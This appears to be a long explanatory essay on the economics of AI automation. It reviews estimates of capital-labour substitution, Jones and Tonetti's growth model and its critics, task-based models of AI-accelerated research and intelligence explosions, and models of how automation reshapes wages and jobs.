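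Firms rarely face a change in prices alone, though. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, reports that capital per worker in the US private sector grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1987 to 2021, while wages relative to the cost of capital grew by 0.9 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an elasticity of nearly 2. But machines were also taking over new tasks in those years, which would have led firms to buy more of them even if wages had stood still. To separate the two effects, economists have to assume something about how technology changed. Under an assumption that Young calls heroic, the elasticity is about 0.5.

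The widest survey of this work, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. The imprecise estimates tended to be larger, which suggests that researchers and journals had favoured large, statistically significant results. Correcting for this bias lowers the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to better methods, such as comparing industries instead of countries, lowers it to 0.3, with 0.6 at the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval.

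Other estimates of σ are higher. Young cites another survey, of US studies only, that gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87, and Jones and Tonetti cite Oberfield and Raval's estimates of 0.5 to 0.7. If all of these are upper bounds on σ, as Jones and Tonetti argue, 0.3 is a reasonable choice. But 0.5 is hard to rule out, and using it instead of 0.3 means that automating cognitive work raises output by 50 percent rather than 19 percent, before any workers move to other work.

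There is more direct evidence that production is inflexible in the short run. Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies of how firms cope when a supplier fails or a price jumps, which find elasticities of substitution between inputs well below 1 and sometimes close to zero. Firms would have much more time to adjust to AI than to these shocks, so the long-run elasticities are likely to be higher.

A low σ also makes sense given how a single firm works. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), each firm needs its production steps in fixed proportions and can't substitute one for another. Under some further assumptions, many such firms together behave like an economy with a CES production function, where some substitution is possible. The paper assumes that σ is below 1 in that economy, so it explains how a low value could arise but is not evidence for one.

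The fall in computers' income share, from 4.3 to 3.0 percent, suggests that σ is below 1 but isn't evidence for 0.3 over 0.9. If computing had become 100 times cheaper relative to other inputs and taken over no new tasks, a σ of 0.3 would have cut its share to about 0.2 percent. Under the same assumptions, the actual fall to 3.0 percent would fit a σ of about 0.92.

Computers did take over new tasks in that period, which raised their share, so the true σ is lower than 0.92. How much lower depends on how many tasks they took over. Jones and Tonetti got their data on this by asking an AI research tool to classify tasks decade by decade.

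The type of capital may matter too. In *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, a study of European countries, Jerbashian (2026) finds that traditional capital and labour are complements. Information technology and intellectual property, the categories closest to AI, substitute for labour with an elasticity above 1. The overall elasticity is still below 1 but has been rising.

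Jerbashian's result is good evidence that software replaces workers, but it leaves open whether one task can replace another, so it may not count against the weak-link view. A firm that replaces its filing clerks with a database has swapped labour for software within one task. It has not found a way to get by with less filing by doing more of something else.

### Whether past estimates describe AI

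Most of these estimates come from decades of gradual change, when the new machines were tractors, robots and office computers. Matthew Barnett's 2025 model, published as Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, uses different evidence and produces much larger estimates.

Barnett had GPT-4o sort the tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and found that 34 percent of them could be done remotely. In the model, AI systems join the workforce as remote workers until there are 100 to 1,000 times as many as today, and half of the people they displace take up non-remote work. With σ at 0.5, GDP roughly doubles. With σ at 10, it grows more than tenfold, and Barnett thinks this case more likely. (Worked through, the production function gives about 30-fold growth with 100 times as many remote workers and 300-fold with 1,000 times as many.)

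The lower result is almost what Jones and Tonetti's formula would give. With 34 percent of costs automated and σ at 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1.52 if no displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If half of them move, those tasks get 26 percent more labour and the factor becomes 1.9. Barnett leaves out capital, so a shortage of trucks or buildings cannot limit what these workers produce. Apart from that, the two models differ almost entirely in their values for σ. Barnett calls 0.5 a pessimistic lower bound, but it was Jones and Tonetti's main value in January and is higher than the one they use now.

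Barnett's case for a high σ rests mainly on the Covid-19 pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell only 9.2 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and part of that fall came from millions of people who stopped working altogether. Barnett argues that GDP should have fallen much more if remote work were a poor replacement for in-person work. Fitting the model to US data since 2008 gives a σ of 12.9, which Barnett says to take with "a huge grain of salt".

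The pandemic doesn't really test how much a few unautomated tasks hold output down. Accountants working from home did the same accounting as before, and nurses, farm workers and lorry drivers kept working in person. The tasks that moved online were also the easiest to move, and large government payments supported spending throughout. Barnett needs to know how well the economy would do with far more accounting but the same amount of nursing, and 2020 didn't show that.

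Barnett partly anticipates this objection, noting that output may have held up because many jobs done in offices could have been done from home all along. Barnett replies that AI could then take over a larger share of work, and the gain would still be large.

An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman, which Barnett cites, found that jobs that can be done entirely from home account for a larger share of US wages, 46 percent. With that share and σ at 0.5, output would rise by 85 percent rather than 52 percent if displaced workers did not move to other work. For output to grow tenfold at that σ, AI would have to automate tasks that make up 90 percent of costs, or 68 percent if everyone it displaced could move and be equally productive.

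Barnett also uses the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers as a stand-in for the elasticity between remote and non-remote work. He takes one survey of 72 studies to suggest a true value of about 4. But Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, in *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable Than Commonly Thought*, reviewed 729 estimates from 76 studies and concluded that the US value is between 0.6 and 0.9. Because the two surveys cover much the same literature and reach values on opposite sides of 1, this evidence can't settle whether the elasticity between remote and non-remote work is above or below 1.

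Even a correct estimate of today's σ might not hold for a change as large as the one Barnett has in mind. In a hypothetical economy that sells insurance policies and roofs, a policy takes three hours of remote work and one hour on site, and a roof takes one hour of remote work and three on site. Customers are equally happy with either. With 100 hours of each kind of work, the economy makes 25 policies and 25 roofs.

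If this economy gets more remote work, an extra remote hour is at first worth exactly as much as an extra on-site hour, because the economy can switch from roofs to policies. An economist who measured σ at this stage would find it infinite. But once there are 300 remote hours, all 100 on-site hours go into making 100 policies, and no roofs are made. Output has doubled, and further remote work adds nothing. In Barnett's model, σ stays at 10 even when remote work grows a thousandfold, so output can't hit a limit like this.

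The same caution applies to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, which also comes from much smaller changes than the ones they apply it to. With AI, σ might be higher because firms would have strong reasons to find ways around the tasks that hold them up, as recording got around the limits of the concert hall. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) objects that the model's basic parameters come from more than 40 years of data and may not stay the same as AI improves.

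Coey also objects that innovation in the model raises productivity across all tasks at once, whereas in practice companies would aim it at the bottlenecks. In the model, each task is done by either a person or a machine, which leaves out people who use AI to do a bottleneck task faster, such as an electrician who uses it to find a fault in minutes.

Those two points could matter more than the exact value of σ. Once cognitive work is unlimited, output is proportional to $X_r$, so every 1 percent improvement in the remaining tasks raises output by 1 percent. With σ at 0.3, making nurses, builders and their equipment 20 percent more productive would then raise output by about as much as making cognitive work unlimited did.

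## How growth unfolds in production and research as tasks are automated

The gains calculated so far assume a single jump in what AI can do. In practice, machines take over tasks over decades, and part of the extra output funds research that improves the next machines. Jones and Tonetti build this feedback loop into a growth model, set its speed using 70 years of US data, and project how long the tasks still done by humans would slow it.

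### The loop between ideas and machines

In the model, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which adds to a stock of ideas, $Q$:

$$\dot Q = q\,R^{\lambda}\,Q^{\phi}$$

Here $\dot Q$ is the flow of new ideas, $R$ is research spending and $q$ sets the scale. Because $\lambda$ is 1, doubling research spending doubles the flow of new ideas. But $\phi$ is −2, so ideas get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows. If the stock doubles, research spending must rise eightfold to keep the stock growing at the same percentage rate.

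New ideas improve machines much more than people. A 1 percent rise in $Q$ makes machines about 4.1 percent more productive at their tasks and people 0.5 percent more productive at theirs. As with the clerk's invoices, firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply. The gain then builds up over time, because the machine improves by 4 percent a year and the person it replaced would have barely improved. Higher output then pays for more research, so the next task is automated sooner.

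The 0.5 percent for people is an assumption. Jones and Tonetti think that without computers, a graduate today would probably not be much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950.

### How much past growth depended on automation

To find out how fast machines have improved, Jones and Tonetti split total factor productivity (TFP) growth into two parts:

$$g_{\text{TFP}} = g_0 + s_K\,(g_k - g_\ell)$$

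The first part of growth, $g_0$, is people getting better at their tasks plus any improvement not tied to particular tasks. The second part is capital's share of income, $s_K$, multiplied by the gap between the rate at which machines improve, $g_k$, and the rate at which people improve, $g_\ell$. For US private business since 1950, the numbers are roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, so practically all of the growth came from machines improving faster than people.

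Nobody can observe the −0.1 directly, so Jones and Tonetti calculate it from the growth in labour's productivity, which was 2.3 percent a year. Some of this growth came from people doing fewer kinds of task and so having more hours for each one they kept. If people hand over 1.7 percent of their remaining tasks each year and σ is 0.3, this concentration alone adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points. Subtracting that from 2.3 leaves about −0.1 points as the growth from people getting better at their tasks.

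The step assumes that the tasks automated first use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to do well at what people find hard, such as chess, and badly at what people find easy, such as walking. If the assumption holds, $g_0$ is at most −0.1, and machines outpaced people by at least 3.6 points.

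If firms had stopped handing over tasks to machines in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023. The actual share that year was 42 percent. As capital's share fell, the machines' rapid improvement would have contributed less and less to growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023, or 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points a year, would have disappeared.

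The loss is 57 percent when σ is 0.1. When σ is 0.5, it is 134 percent, so productivity would have fallen. Freezing automation in a single industry in 1987 removes 57 percent of later TFP growth in motor vehicles and 50 percent in both retail and software. The computer industry loses only 20 percent, partly because most of its growth came from $g_0$. The estimate for all private business has also changed between versions. In a February 2026 talk, Jones and Tonetti put automation's share of past economic growth at "around half".

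The weakest part of the calculation is the 1.7 percent, which depends on an AI tool's classification of tasks. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry that existed in 1950 and that a person could in principle do, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to get margins of error, but the March version has none.

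Halving the automation rate almost eliminates the result. Machines then improve only 0.1 points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6, and $g_0$ can explain 1.1 of the 1.2 points of growth. Jones and Tonetti leave the lost-growth figure blank in this case, but their formula would put it below 4 percent. Because the method gives lower bounds, automation could still have been important, but the data would no longer show it.

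The rate since 1950 would be half of what ChatGPT reported if the right figure for 2023 were 64 percent of tasks instead of 81, and an error of that size is plausible. It could come from counting tasks as automated when someone still supervises the machine, or from requiring every task to have existed in 1950, which leaves out work that people have taken up since. The 87 percent is best read as conditional on ChatGPT's history of automation being about right.

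### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti simulate their model with two rates of AI progress. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth had stayed at 2 percent. Jones gave slightly higher figures in slides from May 2026, with income 15 percent above trend and growth reaching 2.6 percent.

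In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040 (13 percent in the May slides). Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. Since income can't literally be infinite, this result means that growth keeps accelerating until a limit outside the model, such as energy or land, stops it.

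The two futures differ in what happens to an extra 1 percent of output as it goes round the loop. It pays for 1 percent more research, which eventually adds a third of a percent to the stock of ideas. Those ideas raise output by a further amount, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ:

$$\Phi=\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\left(\theta_\ell+\frac{s_K}{1-s_K}\,\theta_k\right)$$

The terms $\theta_\ell$ and $\theta_k$ measure the effects of ideas on people and machines, and in the first simulation they are 0.5 and 4.13. With capital's share at 36 percent, Φ is about 0.95, so each round adds a little less than the one before. In the second simulation, $\theta_k$ is 9.96 and Φ is about 2, so each round adds about twice as much as the last and growth explodes. The explosion still takes around 40 years, because people do enough essential tasks to hold output back until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

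If the historical pattern continues, Φ is so close to 1 that growth in the distant future is very hard to predict. With the population growing by 1 percent a year, the formula for long-run growth, Φ/(1 − Φ) times population growth, gives 19 percent a year. If Φ were 0.90, it would give 9 percent, and if Φ were 1 or above, growth would explode. The choice of σ alone can determine whether it does. Jones and Tonetti's shortcut for estimating Φ from the automation rate and σ gives roughly 0.9 when σ is 0.2 and 1.3 when σ is 0.5. A critic who thinks σ is 0.5 should therefore expect growth to explode eventually even if AI only continues past trends, though this would take longer than in the second simulation, where Φ is much higher.

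### Whether the last tasks ever go

Each simulation has three possible endings. People may keep 3 percent of tasks for good, machines may take over every task by some date, or the human share may shrink towards zero without reaching it. If automation follows its historical pattern, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines take over every task, but falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve, if people keep 3 percent. We can't tell from past data which ending is right, because the US was still far from automating every task in 2023.

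Growth can explode even if humans always do some tasks, provided that the share of tasks they do shrinks fast enough. Growth explodes this way in the middle case of the second simulation. The model in Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) also reaches full automation only in the limit. The last human task may never disappear, and its disappearance would make little difference to growth.

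In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo asks whether growth needs the last tasks left to people at all. He separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. In his model, AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. As computing power grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may stay with people. Output then grows with computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

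The distinction matters because Jones and Tonetti make every task essential by setting σ below 1. The jobs they expect people to keep for several decades include rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten classroom and playing professional sports. A great deal of other work would stop if nobody could rewire buildings, but factories and laboratories could run without professional football. People with very high incomes might still spend most of their income on football, care and teaching provided by humans. Measured total output would then grow slowly, for the reason Baumol gave, even if the supply of factory goods were growing explosively.

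Bayesian Investor similarly argues that people may keep doing dementia care and sports, but that these aren't "needed for expanding Elon Musk's empire". The blogger expects general-purpose robots around 2030 and, with them, growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. In the blogger's view, robots already have software that can learn about as well as people, and mainly lack training data, computing power and fairly ordinary hardware engineering. Jones and Tonetti's data also end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

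The post says that these assumptions should produce its growth forecast when put into the model, but doesn't do the calculation. The model's own numbers are enough for a rough version. Suppose machines take over every remaining task in 2030, so that output depends only on the number and quality of machines. Capital is worth 2.5 years of output, the economy invests 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, so the capital stock grows by 3 percent a year at first (0.20/2.5 − 0.05).

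If machines also get 4.1 percent better every year, as they have historically, output grows by about 7 percent in 2030 and 11 percent in 2040. If they get 10 percent better, as in the computer industry, growth is 13 percent in 2030 and 27 percent in 2040. These figures leave out any speed-up in research, which would raise the later ones. The blogger's forecast is therefore possible in the model, but it requires more than general-purpose robots by 2030. Excavators, power stations and chemical plants would also have to improve about as fast as computers, or society would have to invest far more than a fifth of its output.

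General AI could well automate the last tasks all at once, and growth would then be much faster than in the historical simulation, but somebody or something would still have to build the machines. On timing, Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 DARPA race, a US government contest for driverless vehicles.

The blogger's other complaint, that the model has a fixed list of tasks, is less damaging. When tasks are complements, a new essential task is another possible bottleneck, so adding it could reduce output. Jones and Tonetti also explored a version in which new goods bring new tasks, and say it gave many of the same predictions.

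Coey's more basic criticism is that AI may change the loop itself by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, which would make $\phi$ less negative. On the historical pattern, a small rise in $\phi$, from −2 to −1.85, would be enough to push Φ past 1, and a rise to −1 would bring Φ to about 1.4. Nobody has measured whether AI has had such an effect. Judging by the 40 years the model needs with Φ at 2, the effect would also take decades to show fully in incomes.

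Coey also suggests counting AI systems as a separate stock of digital workers, which companies could expand much faster than factories. The new label would change little, because the model already treats an AI that can do a task as a machine that replaces a person at that task. Faster expansion would change a lot for desk work, but nothing for wiring and nursing until the digital workers had robotic bodies.

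Coey also objects that the model has only one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. Coey doesn't offer an alternative, conceding that "it takes a model to beat a model". Autor labels the two sides of the wider debate "bottlenecks vs. feedback loops" in his lecture slides, *LAIbor Economics* (2026). Jones and Tonetti's model includes both, but its feedback loop runs through the output of the whole economy, and a loop inside AI research could be much faster.

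### Which steps in research are hard to speed up

Research also consists of many tasks, and Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who wrote the growth model with Tonetti) applies the task model to it in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his framework, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit the result.

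Suppose it takes 100 days to develop a battery material, with 60 spent on reading, calculation and design and 40 on making and testing samples. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 46 days. If it does that part a hundred times as fast, the project takes 40.6 days. The first tenfold improvement saves 54 days, but the second saves only 5.4. In a software project where AI can speed up 95 of the 100 days of work, the same two improvements cut the total to 14.5 days and then to about 6.

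Benjamin Jones calls the value of a further improvement the "marginal returns to intelligence". These returns are low for the battery and high for the software, so we can't predict from a single benchmark score how much a new model will speed up science. A smarter AI could also help in a way the example leaves out, by picking more promising samples. If only half as many needed testing, the physical part would take 20 days and the project could finish in little more than that. How often better thinking can replace experiments varies by field, and it may be the most important unknown in the calculation.

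He and colleagues have since estimated such gains from data on real research work in Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), which covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude. The study divides science into 7,262 tasks across 34 fields, according to a Chinese news summary, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). If researchers made full use of what AI can do now, AI would take over 27 to 52 percent of their hours, with a median of 38 percent. Research output would be 2.02 times as high in statistics and 1.96 times in computer science.

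In a second scenario, AI does all research work that needs no physical activity. Output could then rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026). A simple rule gives roughly the same numbers. If AI takes over work that took half of researchers' hours, and they spend the time they save on the rest, output doubles. By the same rule, output rises 15-fold if people keep only the work that took about 7 percent of their hours, and three- or fourfold if they keep between a quarter and a third.

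Both scenarios describe what would be possible, not what is happening. The second also assumes that AI can do every non-physical task, including choosing the research question, which it can't yet do reliably. If the number of statistics papers rose fifteenfold but chemists and biologists had no time to run the studies those papers propose, the total value of the papers would rise by much less.

Scientists already report work piling up at the slow steps. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of more than 600 scientists and 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. In a 40-hour week, that would raise output by about a fifth if the extra hours were as useful as the others. But they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, so some of the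 saved time may only add to the ideas waiting for laboratory tests.

People also use AI much more for some steps than for others. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that, among 1,819 academics, reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. Even so, 98 percent of survey respondents, who had signed up for an AI research plan, expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The reason they gave most often was faster completion of tasks. Benjamin Jones's framework starts from faster tasks, and bottlenecks then determine how much faster discoveries come.

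### A ceiling on self-improving AI

AI research has few physical steps, and speeding it up produces better AI for the next round of research. If that loop became strong enough to keep accelerating without more chips or researchers, the result would be a software-driven intelligence explosion. Tadepalli (2026) applies the task model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* to work out what such an explosion would require.

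Simpler models treat all research effort as interchangeable. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks, so raising it is like having more AI researchers of the same ability.

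If AI can do a share α of the tasks and $L$ human researchers concentrate on the rest, even unlimited AI labour can't raise research capacity above

$$L\,(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

This is the earlier formula for infinite productivity when workers can move, applied to a laboratory instead of an economy. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, well above Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. The table applies the model at Tadepalli's value and shows research capacity as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone, for three sizes of AI workforce.

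| Tasks AI can do | 10 AI researchers per human | 100 per human | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 367 |
| 95% | 11 | 91 | 2,170 |

When AI can do only half of the tasks, increasing the number of AI workers per human from ten to a hundred achieves very little, because the people doing the other half can't keep up. With only ten AI researchers per human, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 95 percent achieves nothing, because the ceiling rises sixfold but there isn't enough AI labour to get anywhere near it. The ceiling also depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.3 and 90 percent of tasks were automated, the ceiling would be 27 times human capacity instead of 367 times.

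Explosive growth therefore requires fast progress in both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli expresses each as a return on research. If the return on efficiency is above 1, doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the supply of AI labour. If the return on capability is above 1, it more than doubles the ceiling. If either return stays below 1, progress eventually slows. AI never does quite all the research in this model, but growth can still explode if the human share shrinks quickly enough.

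Tadepalli estimates capability by the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that an AI can complete in half of its attempts. The evaluation group METR has found that this length doubles every four to seven months. The resulting return is 3.45 for capability, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The return for efficiency is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew each input at random from its uncertainty distribution, 49 percent of the draws produced an explosion.

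The 49 percent figure leaves the outcome highly uncertain. The finding that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of draws is more useful. No draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of that progress differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements could change the result substantially.

The model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not what they would need to train new models and test ideas. Tadepalli acknowledges that a shortage for either purpose could prevent an explosion. Even if one happened, better AI would still have to raise output in an economy where people do physical work. Coey is right that the growth model omits this loop, but adding it would mostly shorten the wait for better machines without removing the limits on building them.

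### Competence and coordination

All of these models let AI take over a task as soon as it can do the task cheaply enough. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay from Google DeepMind, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that such models are incomplete because firms compete as teams. They distinguish two capability thresholds. AI becomes supercompetent when it surpasses human experts at individual skills such as coding, and supercooperative when AI agents work together so well that larger teams produce more per member. They call AI that has crossed both thresholds artificial superintelligence.

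Human teams have an advantage because people are good at different things. The other summary from the Chinese outlet 新智元, *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), describes a test of 100 people in six subjects, from mathematics to culture. A person's score in one subject only weakly predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32 percent better than random pairs. A thousand copies of one AI model all have the same weaknesses, so adding copies increases the amount of work they can do but doesn't remove those weaknesses.

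*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), the working paper behind the essay, scores coordination by how productivity changes as a firm's workforce grows. When the score is below 1, output per member rises and then falls as the team grows. In one example, an AI-only firm works best with about seven copies of the AI. When the score is above 1, every new member makes the others more productive, and a single AI-only firm could dominate a large market.

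Today's AI teams fall far short of that. 新智元 reports that their output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produce only three to five times as much. On tasks where each step depends on the last, adding agents has cut performance by 39 to 70 percent.

In the paper's miniature economy, six programmers, six writers and two coordinators compete with AI. When the AI's coordination score is fixed at 0.96 and its skill improves slightly, it gradually replaces the human specialists in mixed teams. When its skill is fixed at a high level and its coordination score rises from 0.80, all 12 specialists keep their jobs until the score reaches 0.8521. AI-only firms can then undercut the human ones, and all 12 lose their jobs at once. This happens well before the score reaches 1 because AI-only firms don't need perfect coordination to be cheaper.

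We can't predict from an economy of 14 people when any of this might happen, and there is no agreement on what the exact scores correspond to in real firms. Regulation, competition between AI suppliers or a shortage of computing power could also stop one AI firm from taking over a market. Imas expects the effects to appear in wages before employment or market structure, so stable employment would be weak evidence that little is changing.

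In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate tasks one at a time, which is a reason to doubt forecasts based on the historical automation rate. If AI-only firms could replace human ones, many tasks would be automated together, and the slow pace until then would have given little warning. This is most plausible for work done entirely on computers, since an AI-only construction company, for example, would still need robots that can lay bricks.

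## What happens to the tasks a worker keeps

When AI takes over part of a job, the worker has fewer tasks but the same number of hours. The worker can use the spare hours to do the remaining tasks better or to serve more customers, or the firm can decide it needs fewer people. We can't tell which will happen just by counting the tasks AI can do.

### How spare time improves the other tasks

Gans and Goldfarb follow Kremer in assuming that the qualities of a job's tasks multiply together to determine the quality of the finished product. They also assume that a worker has a fixed amount of time and does a task better when spending more time on it. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spreads the same hours over the remaining tasks and does them better, and these improvements multiply together in the finished product. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

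A toy case with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. A job has four tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day that the worker gives it. An even split works best, so each task has a quality of 1/4 and output is (1/4)⁴, or 1/256. Then a free machine takes over one task and does it at quality θ (theta). The worker now has a third of the day for each of the other three, and output becomes

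$$\theta\times\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3=\frac{\theta}{27}$$

This is greater than 1/256 when θ is above 27/256, or about 0.11. The worker achieved 0.25 on the same task, so a machine can be less than half as good as the worker and still improve the product.

After a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the remaining tasks and does them better, so the machine must be better to take over a second or third task than to take over the first.

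| Task handed over | Output before | Output after | Worker's quality on that task | Quality the machine must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/256 | θ/27 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Second | θ/27 | θ²/4 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Third | θ²/4 | θ³ | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | θ³ | θ⁴ | 1 | 1 |

If the machine's quality is between 0.25 and 1, the best product comes from automating three tasks and keeping a person on the fourth.

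These thresholds hold only if twice the time gives twice the quality. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the first machine has to be 65 percent as good as the worker instead of 42 percent. If extra time doesn't help at all, the machine has to be as good as the worker. Extra time may help a lawyer find a better argument, but it won't help a cashier scan the shopping any better.

Machines also cost money, which changes how firms adopt them. Suppose a perfect day's work in the toy job is worth $100,000, so the worker alone produces $391. A machine of quality 0.5 does one task and rents for $3,000 a day. The first machine adds $1,461 to the day's output, the second $4,398 and the third $6,250. Automating one task therefore raises the return to automating the next, which is the first of Gans and Goldfarb's three results.

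One machine brings in less than its rent in this example. Two bring in $5,859 and rent for $6,000, while three bring in $12,109 and rent for $9,000. The firm therefore rents three machines or none. The second result is that adoption can come in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly. When machine quality rises from 0.45 to 0.46, the firm goes from renting no machines to automating three-quarters of the job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* also finds that automation comes in lumps, but there the cause is the order of steps in a workflow.

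Third, pay can rise. With three machines of quality 0.5, the firm has $3,500 a day left after rent, up from $391, and it can't make a profit without the worker. If firms compete for such workers, much of the gain should go into wages.

Firms also choose which tasks to automate, and their choices can lower workers' pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) point out that some tasks pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, because of bargaining, licensing rules or social norms. Firms gain the most from automating these tasks. A worker who loses such a task may also lose the extra pay, even if the rest of the job becomes more productive.

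### Whether the expert tasks go or stay

Pay also depends on how many other people can do the tasks that remain. Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost some of their harder tasks, such as checking stock against specifications, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing.

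Between 1980 and 2018, the number of US bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

Autor and Thompson explain the difference by assuming that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its tasks that machines don't do, and that people who can do a hard task can also do easier ones. The hardest remaining task is therefore a barrier to entry. When a machine takes over that task, more people qualify for the job, so employment rises and wages fall. When a machine takes over only the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and wages rise.

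To test this, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks 303 US occupations had lost, kept or added. They scored the expertise each task requires by the vocabulary in its description. A description that uses a rare word tied to one field, such as "conduit" for electricians, gets a high score. Some of the rankings are odd, such as dental assistants placing above computer scientists, but occupations with higher scores generally pay more, even when the workers have similar education.

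When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages were about 18 percent higher. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5 percent lower employment, with a standard error of 2 points. By contrast, when an occupation's list of tasks grew by 10 percent, wages were about 3 percent higher and employment about 14 percent higher. Losing tasks is therefore different from losing expertise, and an exposure score that only counts tasks misses the loss of expertise.

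These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also looked at what would happen to each occupation if it lost only its routine tasks, which computers were most likely to take over. The wage result held. The employment result was close to zero until they dropped lathe, textile machine, office machine and telephone operators, four occupations that had shrunk dramatically.

Autor and Thompson dropped these four jobs because their model assumes that every job keeps some work that machines can't do, and automation and foreign competition had left them with very little. Dropping them is fair in a test of partial automation, but it means that the theory does not cover the jobs where automation goes furthest.

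Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks may have lost jobs because firms needed only a limited amount of bookkeeping, not because too few people qualified. They also couldn't separate wage changes for people already in an occupation from the effect of different people moving into it.

AI could remove either the expertise a job requires or the tasks that support that expertise. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives ride-hailing as an example of technology that removes the expertise but leaves the work. A driver with a navigation app no longer needs to know the city. In accounting, technology removes the supporting tasks and leaves the expertise. The same AI system might remove expertise in one occupation and supporting tasks in another.

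### Winners and losers in the same job

Two people with the same job title can also fare differently. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, give each worker a different mix of skills and let the worker choose an occupation. As in the O-ring model, automating a task moves the worker's time to the rest of the job. The change in a worker's log wage is then

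$$\Delta w=\Delta\mu+s\,(a_{\text{rest}}-a_{\text{auto}})$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the change for everyone in the occupation, $s$ is the share of working time that the automated task used to take, and the two $a$ terms are the worker's skill at the rest of the job and at the automated task.

In a hypothetical example, two lawyers each spend half their time reviewing documents and half with clients. One has a skill of 0.5 in document review and 0.1 with clients, and the other has the reverse, so they earn the same. When AI takes over the reviewing, the first lawyer's log wage changes by 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.5), or −0.2, which is a pay cut of 18 percent. The second gets a rise of 22 percent, even though both would have the same exposure score.

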